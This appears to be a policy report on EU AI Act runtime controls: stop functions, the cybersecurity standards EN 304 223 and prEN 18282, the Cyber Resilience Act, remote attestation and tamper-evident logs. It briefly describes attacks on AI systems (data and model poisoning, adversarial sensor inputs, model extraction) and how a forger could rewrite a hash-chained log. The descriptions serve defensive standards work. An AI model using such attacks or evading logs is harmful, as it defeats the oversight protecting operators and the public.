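ISO/IEC 42105 extends an earlier specification, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which treats stopping a system as one case of transferring control. Ideally, control passes from the system to someone else within reasonable limits of time and complexity, and with little interruption. The specification also covers the cost of the transfer and the uncertainty on both sides during it. An operator who takes over the water network may not know which valves the AI system has just moved, so a four-second handover could leave the operator confused for several minutes.

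The ISO specification defines a controller as a human "or another external agent", so a second computer could be the controller. That suits the automatic stop in the water network. A computer controller alone would not satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight by natural persons. A provider that used the specification would still have to show what its human overseers can do.

The Spanish guide is less flexible about when people should act. It distinguishes "human in the loop", in which a person approves each action in advance, from "human on the loop", in which the system acts and a person can reverse the result later. For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends having a human in the loop and advises against having one on the loop, because some harm to people's rights is hard to undo. This advice is sensible for social benefits or insulin doses, where a delay of an hour may do no harm,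 but it would not work for a controller that has to adjust pumps every few seconds.

AESIA acknowledges that the volume of actions often makes it impossible to approve each one. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in July 2026 that requiring human oversight for every action by AI agents in finance would probably not be practical. Stopping many agents at once raises further problems. The European draft seems better suited to such systems, since retrospective review is one of its three categories and the provider can match the measure to the time available.

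The guide also requires a mechanism for the system's "immediate deactivation" and a continuity plan for restoring the process it supported. Article 14 instead calls for a halt in a safe state, which may take longer. The difference hardly matters for software that recommends benefit payments, because staff can process the applications by hand the next morning. On the water network, the stop button is meant to prevent a burst, but a provider that took "immediate" literally might cause one by cutting the power to the pumps.

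AESIA's guide is not legally binding, and the agency plans to update it as the standards develop. Until the Commission cites a standard on human oversight, a provider can use the Spanish guide's forced-error test and ISO's analysis of control transfer, but it must justify its choice of safe state and reaction time directly under Article 14.

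## What do the cybersecurity standards require while a system runs?

ETSI's cybersecurity standard for AI, EN 304 223, requires companies to log what a running system does and to limit its access to other systems, but it only recommends monitoring the system's behaviour. JTC 21's draft, prEN 18282, covers detecting and containing attacks in more depth. It could also give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, which ETSI's standard does not.

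The other runtime controls depend on security. For example, the operator of the water network has no reason to press the stop button if someone has falsified the pressure readings.

### From a British code to a European Standard

ETSI's committee on securing AI first met in December 2023 and took over the work of an earlier ETSI group. It had published 16 documents by May 2025, according to its chair, Cadzow (2025). One was the technical specification TS 104 223, which the committee developed from a voluntary UK government code of practice. According to Wired-Gov, the code had gone through a global consultation in 2024, and the specification also builds on guidelines from British and US cybersecurity agencies.

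ETSI published the specification in April 2025 and put a revised text through its approval procedure for European Standards that September. It adopted the text as EN 304 223 on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Its definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code" from which the text originated.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) arranges 13 principles in five phases of a system's life:

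| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and affected entities |
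| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide security updates; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

The principles contain 72 numbered provisions. Not all of the provisions that act at runtime come under maintenance, because a permission that a developer sets during design still limits the system years later.

### What companies must do and what they should do

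The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Under the AI Act, the developer will often be the provider, and the system operator will often be the deployer.

| Function | Provision | Force | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Analyse logs for anomalies, security breaches and unexpected behaviour | Should | Operator |
| Monitoring | Watch for changes in performance that could affect security | Should | Both |
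| Monitoring | Monitor the system's internal states where this helps security | Should | Both |
| Recording | Log system and user actions | Shall | Operator |
| Recording | Keep an audit trail that covers models, datasets and prompts | Shall | Developer |
| Recording | Keep a log of changes to system prompts and other configuration | Should | Developer |
| Permissions | Give the system only the access to other systems that it needs | Shall | Both |
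| Integrity | Release cryptographic hashes of model components shared with others | Shall | Developer |
| Integrity | Be able to restore a known good state | Should | Operator |
| Human responsibility | Build in and maintain capabilities for human oversight | Should | Either or both |
| Human responsibility | Support oversight with technical measures if it serves as a risk control | Shall | Either or both |

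Only one of the four provisions under principle 12, the one on logging, is mandatory. A water company could log months of strange behaviour by its AI system without anyone reading the logs and still meet the principle's requirements.

The logs also serve a narrower purpose than those in the AI Act. Operators "shall log system and user actions" to support security compliance, investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities. A list of logins and commands might be enough for that, even without the pressure readings behind each decision. The standard sets no format or retention period. ETSI (2025) mapped the 13 principles to articles of the AI Act but matched none of them to Article 12, on record-keeping.

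The provision on permissions is more useful as a runtime control. An AI system's permissions on other systems must be "only provided as required for functionality", and companies must assess the risks of granting them. The water controller needs to read sensors and set pump speeds, but not to change alarm thresholds or delete logs. If the company enforces these limits outside the controller, they still hold after an attacker takes it over. An assessor could test them by having the controller attempt a forbidden action.

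The integrity provisions are weaker once the system is running. The water company can use a hash, like the input fingerprint in the recruitment tool's log, to check that it has received the genuine model. The standard also requires operators to have tools for authenticating their AI assets, but it does not require them to check the model again during operation, for example by remote attestation.

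The text requires an audit trail that includes the "lifecycle management" of prompts, which would seem to cover changes to them, but it only recommends a log of changes to system prompts. A developer and an assessor could reasonably disagree about whether such a log is compulsory.

Human oversight is mostly optional too. If the water company counts on its operators to catch false readings as a risk control, technical measures such as an independent pressure display become mandatory. Otherwise, it has only a recommendation to follow. The provider of a high-risk system has no such choice under Article 14 of the AI Act. EN 304 223 also has no provision for a stop function, although it requires companies to test their incident management and recovery plans.

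Another provision lets operators choose security controls partly by cost, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". This is normal in corporate security, but the residents whose street floods have no say in how much risk the water company tolerates. The Commission objected to ISO/IEC 42001 for a similar reason.

### ETSI's companion documents

The most relevant companion to EN 304 223 is ETSI's TS 104 033, *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), which covers the computers that AI systems run on, mainly in data centres and at the edge of networks. It requires a secure boot mechanism, which protects the integrity of the software that starts the machine. The platform must also protect logs from unauthorised access.

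Many of the checks after start-up are again recommendations. The platform should prevent anyone from changing log entries and should verify a model's integrity before using it. It should also offer a service that detects attacks on running models, such as attempts to steal a model or slow it down.

TS 104 033 also recommends a "safe mode" in which, after an attack, the platform would run only a minimal set of tasks, including its own recovery to a predefined normal state. This protects the server, but the water network still needs its own safe state.

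Several other ETSI documents bear on runtime behaviour:

| Document | Type | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| TS 104 224 | Specification | Explaining AI processing, including while the system runs |
| TR 104 032 | Report | Traceability of AI models |
| TR 104 222 | Report | Ways to mitigate attacks |
| TR 104 066 | Report | Security testing of AI |
| TR 104 128 | Report | Examples of how to implement EN 304 223 |
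| TS 104 216 | Specification | Assessing conformance with EN 304 223 |
| AI Common Incident Expression | Work item in 2025 | A common way to describe and share incidents |
| TR 104 159 | Planned report | Applying EN 304 223 to generative AI |

TS 104 224 aims to make the reasons for decisions clear. It does not require a detailed record of each decision, because that could overload fast systems.

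### Why EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity

EN 304 223 is a full European Standard, but the Commission did not request it for the AI Act. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists "None" under the EU directives or regulations that the standard supports.

As of late October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act. A provider can use EN 304 223 as evidence of good security but must still prove that its system complies with Article 15.

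JTC 21's prEN 18282 has no normative references, so a provider can follow it without applying any part of ETSI's EN 304 223. JTC 21 could have given ETSI's requirements legal effect by including such references, and ETSI expected its cooperation with the committee to make them possible.

ETSI's standard can still become binding through a contract. The AI Standards Hub suggests using it as a common baseline in procurement and supplier requirements. If the water company wrote EN 304 223 into its purchase contract, the provider would have to meet the "shall" provisions that apply to developers. The company could also make some recommendations compulsory, such as the log of configuration changes. ETSI offers the text for free, which makes this easier for small buyers.

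### JTC 21's draft for Article 15(5)

prEN 18282 went to public enquiry as a draft dated May 2026. It covers Article 15(5) of the AI Act, on resilience against unauthorised interference. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) sets out a sequence for doing this. The provider describes the system and its surroundings, identifies vulnerabilities and threats specific to AI, and determines which risks are relevant. It then selects measures, tests them and documents the results. The analysis feeds into the risk management that Article 9 requires.

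The draft takes its list of threats from Article 15(5). Four of them are attacks, which might look like this in the water network:

| Threat | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulates data that the model learns from or consults while running | Alters old records so that dangerous pressure looks normal |
| Model poisoning | Manipulates a pre-trained component | Hides a fault in a demand-forecasting model that the provider downloads |
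| Adversarial input, or model evasion | Designs an input that causes a mistake | Shifts a few sensor readings slightly so that the controller speeds up the pumps |
| Confidentiality attack | Extracts or infers sensitive information | Sends thousands of queries and uses the answers to copy the model |

The fifth threat is flaws in the model. For each of the five threats, the draft has one clause each on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it. A further clause covers threats to generative AI.

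To prevent an attack that shifts the sensor readings, the controller might accept data only from authenticated sensors. To detect one, the system might compare each reading with those from neighbouring pipes. It could respond by moving the pumps to a fixed speed, and engineers could resolve the problem by replacing the compromised sensors. A permanent cap on pump speed would be a control, because it would limit the damage even if nobody noticed the attack.

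The draft defines a control as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time, and adds that controls support the system's continued operation within acceptable risk. This differs from the stop function in Article 14, which ends operation. A provider will usually need both, since an attacker who could trigger a full stop could use it to cut off the city's water.

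Under the draft's definition, detection can take place during training, deployment or operation, so it need not happen at runtime. A provider might therefore screen its training data thoroughly and leave the running system's inputs unchecked. The definition alone does not rule this out, although it would be hard to defend for a water controller, whose sensors could be attacked at any time.

The draft also lets a provider use alternative measures if a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because defences against adversarial inputs are still developing, and a fixed list could soon be out of date. But it also gives providers a way to avoid expensive measures. Much depends on the "objective criteria" promised in the draft for deciding whether a measure is adequate. If the criteria are precise,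 an assessor can require an alternative to achieve the same result as the technique it replaces.

### What a provider gains from each

The two texts overlap most on attacks against the model. Both cover, for example, poisoned data and attackers who misuse access to a model. ETSI requires developers who offer a model to outside customers through a software interface to protect it from attacks through that interface, and suggests limiting the rate of queries. That limit would also slow the attacker trying to copy the water controller.

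prEN 18282 and ETSI's EN 304 223 differ on conventional security, which covers attacks that have nothing to do with AI. An intruder might, for example, steal an operator's password and change the pump settings. prEN 18282 leaves conventional security to other standards, while EN 304 223 requires companies to review who can access their models, data and software interfaces. EN 304 223 also sets duties for operators and for the people who manage data, so it is more useful for dividing work between a provider and its customers.

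A provider that starts with EN 304 223 can produce an asset inventory, a threat analysis and a set of permissions now, and reuse them when prEN 18282 is finished. However, this work may not satisfy the later standard. For instance, EN 304 223 requires a threat analysis but only recommends that it cover data poisoning.

The main advantage of prEN 18282, once cited, would be the presumption of conformity. But the draft excludes conventional security, so the presumption may not cover everything a provider has to prove under Article 15(5).

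### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers much of that remaining ground. It applies to "products with digital elements", which include software and connected devices, with or without AI. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act getting ready for CRA compliance in 2026*, the CRA's core product requirements start to apply on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's requirements for Annex III uses. A company that sells the water controller as a product would have to prepare for both laws at once.

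Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI system that is also a product under the CRA counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act on three conditions. The product must meet the CRA's essential requirements, as must the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities, and the declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection required by Article 15. Because of the last condition, a provider must address data poisoning as well as passwords and updates. Following prEN 18282 would be an obvious way to show that it has addressed such attacks.

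The CRA also requires products to record and monitor relevant internal activity, such as access to data or changes to it, but users must be able to opt out. The AI Act gives deployers no right to switch off the logs required by its Article 12. The water controller's provider should therefore keep the two logs separate, so that a customer who turns off the security log does not also lose the evidence of what the controller did.

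The first standard for the CRA came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The Commission had asked for it in February 2025, so it took 21 months, compared with almost 38 for the first AI Act standard. The CRA standard sets out general principles for managing a product's security from design to decommissioning, so, like EN 18286, it concerns how a company works more than what its product must do while running.

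More than 30 other CRA standards are in preparation. The draft standard prEN 40000-1-4, on generic security requirements, is the most likely of these to affect runtime controls in every kind of product. It had not completed a public enquiry when the testing company Applus+ described it in *CRA requirements standards mapping*. Others cover particular products. In August, ETSI released final drafts for 17 product categories, including operating systems, firewalls, wearables and internet-connected toys (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). Several of these drafts require secure default settings and the ability to update products after sale.

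The Commission addressed the CRA request to ETSI as well as to CEN and CENELEC, so these drafts, unlike EN 304 223, can become harmonised standards. None of the 17 categories is specifically for AI systems. An AI feature in a smart toy would have to meet the standard for toys, but the water controller fits none of the categories. The Commission plans a second request to cover products outside the CRA's listed categories, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026).

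The minutes also show that the Commission was working on guidance about how the CRA and the AI Act interact, and hoped to adopt it by the end of 2026. The guidance will cover security requirements, conformity assessment and incident reporting. Providers especially need the advice on reporting, because an attack that made the water controller burst a pipe could be both a cybersecurity incident under the CRA and a serious incident under the AI Act.

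## Can a running AI system prove what software it is running?

A machine with suitable hardware can produce signed evidence of which software and model file it has loaded. This evidence does not show that the software works well, and it reveals little about changes in memory after loading. No standard cited under the AI Act requires such evidence.

### Two meanings of attestation

In conformity assessment, a person or organisation makes an attestation. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that "fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated" (glossary entry *Attestation* from Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative). A provider's declaration that its own product complies is a first-party attestation, and a notified body's certificate is a third-party one. Neither is a legal guarantee by itself.

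In computing, remote attestation is evidence from the machine itself about what software it has loaded. Suppose a notified body has certified version 3.1 of a program that looks for fractures on X-rays, and a hospital uses the program on a cloud company's server. The hospital knows from the certificate that version 3.1 met the requirements. It can use remote attestation to check that the server has loaded version 3.1, rather than an untested version that an engineer installed overnight. Remote attestation does not show whether anyone has assessed version 3.1, so the hospital still needs the certificate.

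### How remote attestation works

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues define the usual terms in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. They describe three main roles. The attester, here the cloud server, produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence. The relying party, here the hospital, uses the result to decide whether to trust the server. The hospital can run the verifier itself or leave it to a specialist company.

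A check of the server would have five steps:

1. Measured start-up. A small program in read-only memory computes a hash of the next program, stores it, and only then runs that program. Each program does the same for the one after it, up to the diagnostic software.
2. Challenge. The verifier sends the server a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
3. Signed evidence. A security chip signs the stored hashes and the nonce with a private key that the server's ordinary software cannot read.
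4. Comparison. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the hashes with reference values, which are the hashes of the approved software.
5. Decision. The hospital's system sends the X-rays or withholds them.

In step 1, the machine records a program's hash before running it, so a tampered program cannot prevent its own hash from being recorded. The nonce stops an attacker from replaying evidence that the server produced before the tampering.

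Software updates complicate step 4. A security patch changes the hash, so the verifier will reject a properly updated server unless someone has also updated the reference values. A 2024 report from ETSI's group on network functions virtualisation, which deals with running telephone and data networks as software on ordinary servers, recommends updating the software and the reference values in parallel. The server may also need to restart to measure everything again from the beginning.

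The evidence describes the software at the moment the machine loaded it. If an attacker later alters the program in memory, the recorded hash stays the same. Hashing the memory again would not solve this, because normal operation constantly changes the memory and therefore the hash. ETSI's report calls attestation at run time an open issue and suggests that, without a way to predict legitimate changes, it would have to be limited to the parts of a system that stay fixed. ETSI's *System architecture specification for execution of sensitive NFV components* (2025) adds that a program that checks other running programs can itself be attacked.

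### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) makes such attacks harder. It is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the operating system, the rest of the machine and the people who administer it. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the hardware encrypts the TEE's memory, detects tampering with it, and signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. The cloud company's staff could therefore run the fracture program without being able to read the X-rays or alter the model.

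Large AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), so protecting the main processor is not enough. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protected area to the GPU and encrypts data moving between the two processors. The verifier then needs evidence from both. If only the main processor is in a trusted execution environment, the GPU remains an opaque device, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). Ordinary remote attestation fails if an attacker could control both processors.

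### Example: is the hospital using the assessed model?

Standard start-up measurements cover programs, but much of what an AI system does depends on its model file. The diagnostic program must therefore hash the model file before loading it and add the hash to the evidence. The hospital can trust this hash because the server has already measured the program that computed it.

Suppose the verifier receives the following evidence one morning. The codes are illustrative and much shorter than real hashes.

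| Component | Reference value | Value in the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware and operating system | 5d20 | 5d20 | Match |
| Diagnostic program | b7e4 | b7e4 | Match |
| Model file | 91ac | 3f68 | No match |

The server has loaded the right program with the wrong model. The hospital's system withholds the X-rays, and radiologists read them without the program until the provider restores version 3.1. The mismatch shows only that the loaded model is not the one the notified body assessed, not whether it is better, worse or malicious.

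Even after a match, the hospital could still send the X-rays to the wrong machine. ETSI's 2024 report describes a remedy in which the signed evidence also contains the TEE's public encryption key. If the hospital encrypts the X-rays with that key, only the environment it has just checked can read them.

If the provider alone supplies the reference values, it could change the model and the reference value together without the hospital noticing. The notified body could prevent this by writing the model's hash into its certificate, which would connect the two meanings of attestation.

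The hospital must also decide what to do when the verifier is out of service. Withholding every X-ray is more secure but could delay treatment in an emergency department. RFC 9334 mentions a watchdog that restarts a device if fresh proof of the device's health stops arriving. That would be reasonable for an office computer, but suddenly restarting the water network's controller could be more dangerous than the missing proof.

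### Logs that reveal tampering

Attestation makes a log more credible because it shows that the approved program is writing the entries. But anyone who can edit the file could still remove entries later.

A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each record includes the hash of the record before it, and its own hash covers both that value and its content. The hospital's log might contain these three records:

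| Record | Content | Hash of previous record | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, model 3.1 loaded | None | a91f |
| 2 | 09:14, scan 5521, no fracture found | a91f | 4c07 |
| 3 | 09:20, radiologist accepts the result | 4c07 | e2b8 |

Suppose the program missed a fracture on scan 5521, and someone at the provider deletes record 2. Record 3 still contains record 2's hash, 4c07, but the record now before it has the hash a91f, so an investigator can see that something is missing.

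A more careful forger would change the reference in record 3 to a91f and recalculate its hash, which might become 77d3. The shortened chain would then be consistent. Deleting record 3 would be even easier, because no later record refers to it. A hash chain by itself therefore gives little protection against someone who can rewrite every record from a given point to the end.

The usual solution is to anchor the chain externally by sending its latest hash at regular intervals to an independent timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time. If the service received e2b8 at 09:30, a chain that ends in 77d3 cannot be the original. The service receives only the hash, not the X-ray results. With hourly anchors, a forger could still remove up to an hour of the newest records, so the right interval depends on how quickly someone might want to hide a mistake.

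Neither method detects an event that the system never recorded. The methods also make lawful deletion harder, because removing personal data from a record changes its hash. Keeping personal data out of the log, as in the recruitment example, avoids this problem too.

ETSI's 2025 specification for telecom servers requires a server to send its log entries to a remote location, protect the integrity and time order of local copies, and give authorised services proof that the entries are intact. It does not prescribe a hash chain. The specification would be a useful model for the AI logging standard.

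### What a match does not prove

A successful check shows which code is running and that it has not been altered, subject to the limits on what happens in memory. It does not show whether the code makes good decisions. The recruitment tool that misread two-column CVs would have passed every check, because the fault was in the approved version. A controller that receives falsified pressure readings would also pass, because attestation does not check whether the input is true.

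The check can also miss changes to settings. In a system built on a language model, changing the system prompt could alter the output as much as changing the model, so the provider would have to measure the prompt too. Systems that keep learning after release are even harder to check, because their model files change legitimately and a fixed reference value would soon be out of date. The provider could attest the program that controls the learning, but that would not show what the model had learned.

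The evidence is also only as reliable as the hardware. Researchers have published attacks on several kinds of TEE, and some of these attacks require physical access to the machine. Manufacturers have moved towards designs with very low overhead "even at the cost of giving up resistance to physical attacks", according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI. This matters in the hospital example because the cloud company, one of the parties the hospital wants to check, has physical access to the server. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a verifier might trust only specific devices, such as those on its owner's premises.

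### How much does it cost?

Most of the overhead comes from running the model in a protected environment, and estimates vary widely. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith tested two language models on one GPU with and without protection. Protected requests took 21% longer for the smaller model and 27% longer for the larger one, and the GPU's total output fell by 15% and 17%, respectively. The researchers, who work at Mozilla, suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity. They had switched off Secure Boot, which checks the start-up software, so the configuration they tested was not fully secured.

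Asad and Grunseid found a much smaller slowdown on Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their throughput when answering requests, but poorly configured ones, and some that handled long inputs and short answers, lost 30–40%. Training slowed by 10–13%. Much of the difference depended on how the software sent commands to the GPU. In a synthetic test, sending about 181 separate commands for each step made the protected system 2.41 times slower than the unprotected one. When the software bundled the commands, the protected system took 4% longer.

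Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which would benefit from a low figure, but they changed only the protection settings between paired runs and also published the unfavourable results. The overhead for a hospital would probably depend more on its provider's engineers than on the hardware.

Neither of these experiments timed the attestation itself. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system that adds checks on individual applications, took 1.18 seconds to complete an attestation with an Nvidia H200 GPU, only about 1% longer than the hardware's built-in procedure. A hospital could easily accept this delay at the start of each session. For the water controller, a check before every five-second calculation would use almost a quarter of the time available, so checking at start-up and then every few minutes would be more practical.

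### Where European standards stand

JTC 21 has no publicly listed project with "attestation" in its title. But Portail Qualité's sheet lists only about half of the committee's unfinished documents, so there could be one among the rest. The committee could also add a clause on attestation to its cybersecurity draft without starting a new project.

ETSI's most advanced work on this is in telecommunications. Its 2025 specification requires servers for sensitive network functions to support hardware-based remote attestation. ETSI's *Identity Management and Security Specification* (2026) requires a network function to pass attestation before it receives the identity document it needs to authenticate itself to other functions. A network operator could therefore keep an altered firewall program from joining the network. The specification follows RFC 9334, and the IETF (2025) commented on ETSI's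 work in September 2025, so the two bodies already coordinate.

These texts show that a standards body can specify attestation as a mandatory requirement. But they are group specifications rather than European Standards, and they reflect the views of one ETSI group.

ETSI's committee on securing AI has concentrated on the model. Its technical report on traceability, TR 104 032, covers ways to verify a model's origin, integrity or purpose, including watermarks, according to AI Standards Hub's *Traceability of AI Models* (2024). A watermark can help an owner recognise a stolen model, but it does not show which model a server has loaded. The committee's baseline standard, EN 304 223, requires hashes for shared model components but does not require any check while the system runs.

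Two of ETSI's drafts for the Cyber Resilience Act come closer. *Cybersecurity requirements for boot managers* (2026) covers the programs that start a computer. According to the text in the EVS catalogue, it includes attestation services only if they serve the start-up process itself, so it does not cover attestation of an AI system that runs afterwards. The other draft, EN 304 635, *Cybersecurity requirements for Virtualisation Execution Stack (VES) and Container Execution Stack (CES)* (2026), covers software that runs virtual machines and containers, which are isolated packages of software. Its entry in the Lithuanian catalogue gives the public enquiry period as 14 July to 14 September 2026.

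A future AI standard would not have to start from nothing:

| Existing text | What it could supply | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 9334 | Terms for the roles and messages | Informational, with no protocol to test |
| RFC 9711 | A token format for attestation claims | Does not settle which software is acceptable |
| IETF draft on reference values (CoRIM) | A common format for approved hashes | Still a draft in March 2026 |
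| ETSI's 2025 server specification | Mandatory rules for hardware and logs | Written for telecommunications |
| ETSI's 2026 identity specification | A duty to attest before granting access | Written for telecommunications |

The IETF draft, listed in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, may be the most useful of these for the hospital. A common format would let a notified body publish the hashes of an approved system once, and every hospital's verifier could read them.

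### Should a standard require it?

The AI Act's assessments apply to a particular version of a system, but a deployer that uses the system through someone else's server cannot directly check which version it is getting. Attestation would let the deployer do so. It would also reveal any change to the model file at the next check, which would help people find the substantial modifications that Article 12 logs are meant to identify. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that several companies already sell AI services that run in TEEs, which makes it easier to argue that attestation belongs to the "state of the art" that standards must reflect.

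The recent measurements make cost a fairly weak objection for large cloud services. It is more serious for small providers and for older or simpler devices without the necessary chips. If the AI system runs on a computer inside the hospital, checking the model file locally at start-up might achieve most of the benefit for much less money.

Dependence on a few manufacturers is a bigger problem. The verifier has to trust the company that made the chip and installed or certified its signing key, and anyone who steals such keys can forge evidence. All three systems measured above combined Intel processors with Nvidia GPUs. A European standard that prescribed Intel's and Nvidia's methods would strengthen those companies' position and could fail if researchers found a serious flaw in either product. A safer standard would specify the result, for example that a deployer can obtain fresh, signed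 evidence of the model version in use, and leave the choice of hardware open.

Open-source developers have already objected to a similar requirement. On GitHub, merlijn-sebrechts complained in *Please give your feedback on EU CRA standards for container runtime systems* that the first public version of EN 304 635 required projects such as MicroK8s to support TEEs without any extra set-up. ETSI may have changed the requirement before the enquiry, since in April it still expected substantial changes to the draft.

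Attestation could also exclude people who modify their software. If a hospital modifies an open-source diagnostic program and compiles it, the hash will no longer match the original developer's reference value, even if the new version is safer. RFC 9334 allows whoever runs the verifier to set the policy for what counts as acceptable, so the manufacturer does not have to decide. A standard could let the hospital register its own reference values, provided that the hospital also takes responsibility for assessing the modified system.

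## How could an assessor test a runtime control?

An assessor can test a stop function by triggering it several hundred times under realistic conditions and measuring how long the system takes to stop each time. For most of the uses in Annex III, though, the provider carries out the assessment itself. An update can also invalidate earlier test results.

### Who assesses the system?

Article 43 sets out two procedures for the uses in Annex III. Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider assesses its own system. Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendments, the procedure depends on the type of system:

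| System | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards or common specifications applied in full | Internal control or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, with neither available or neither applied in full | Notified body |
| Biometrics, with a standard cited under a restriction | Notified body, for the restricted part only |
| Other Annex III uses, such as the water controller | Internal control |
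| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as the infusion pump | The procedure in the product law, extended to the AI Act's requirements |
| Products that also fall under Annex III | The procedure in the product law |

If a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs a notified body, the market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules for products on the market, acts as one.

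So nobody outside the provider has to press the water controller's stop button or read the recruitment tool's log before release. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to these uses, but it must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

Internal control consists of three checks, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation against the requirements of Section 2, and checks that its design and development process matches the documentation. None of these checks involves running the system, and the duty to test comes from Article 9. A provider could complete all three checks without noticing that it had tested its stop button badly.

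A notified body is harder to satisfy because, under Annex VII, it can require the provider to do further tests and must carry out suitable tests itself if the provider's are inadequate.

### Are there enough notified bodies?

Demand for notified bodies depends partly on the standards. If the Commission has not cited the missing standards or adopted common specifications by December 2027, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessment.

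The legislators acknowledged in July 2026 that member states were late setting up their conformity assessment frameworks. They tried to speed up the work by letting a body apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, where that product law has such a procedure. A designation covers only certain types of AI system, so a body that wants to assess face recognition would presumably need the codes for remote biometric identification and for systems that process images.

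Notified bodies for medical devices and other products can at first assess high-risk AI without a separate designation, if an authority has already checked their independence and competence. The EU amendment requires them to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. It is unclear what happens to a body that applies on time but is still waiting when the requirements for products begin that August. Recital 18 describes this temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in January 2028. The article sets only a deadline for applying and should prevail over the recital, but a manufacturer planning a 2028 launch would be wise to ask its notified body about this now.

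The Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment of some biometric systems, including those built on a general-purpose model from the same company. It must assign the work to notified bodies, so its role adds no assessment capacity.

### The draft on conformity assessment

JTC 21 began its draft on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, in October 2024. According to DIN, the draft specifies procedures for internal control and for assessment by a notified body. It is for providers of high-risk systems, but other providers can use it voluntarily. StandICT.eu's *AI Conformity assessment framework (prEN 18285)* gives a different abstract, in which the main audience is organisations that develop and run certification schemes.

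The difference affects how useful the standard would be, because the water controller's provider needs to know how to assess its own product, while a certification company needs rules for accepting clients and issuing certificates. Neither abstract mentions tests for particular controls, so details such as how many times to press a stop button would probably have to come from the human oversight standard. Article 43 is also outside Section 2, so following prEN 18285 would not by itself give a presumption that the system meets any technical requirement.

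### Who can demand the evidence after sale?

Once a system is on the market, a competent authority can use Article 21 of the AI Act to check what the provider did. If the authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must supply the documentation that demonstrates conformity and give access to the automatic logs under its control (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*).

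Which authority supervises an AI system depends on how the system is used. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74* assigns products to the authorities that already supervise them, and banks' AI systems to financial supervisors where the use is directly connected with financial services. Data protection authorities, or bodies that meet the same conditions, supervise AI for law enforcement, migration and justice. The AI Office supervises certain systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, and can order a company to retain data. Such an order could preserve logs that the company might otherwise delete after six months.

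Market surveillance authorities have full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data where they need it for their work. They can see source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other tests and audits have been insufficient. An authority investigating the water controller's stop function would therefore have to test the stop button before requesting the source code.

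A rejected job applicant cannot use these powers directly, but an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority for information and documents that companies keep under the Act. The authority must obtain them from the provider or the employer where necessary. These records seem to include logs, which helps when only the employer has a copy.

### Should a standard prescribe a process or a result?

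A standard could require the pumps to reach a safe speed within five seconds, which a provider can satisfy only with a working machine. If the standard instead required the provider to "establish a documented procedure for determining an appropriate stopping time", a document would be enough.

Process rules suit a standard that covers every sector, because acceptable response times differ. Five seconds may be fine for a water network but is far too long for a robot arm moving towards someone's head. Process rules also stay usable when the technology changes, while a fixed limit can become outdated. A fixed limit may also lead companies to design for the test instead of for safety.

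Process rules are weak in that two companies can follow the same procedure and reach very different results. Under EN 18286, for example, they could make very different decisions about what to log.

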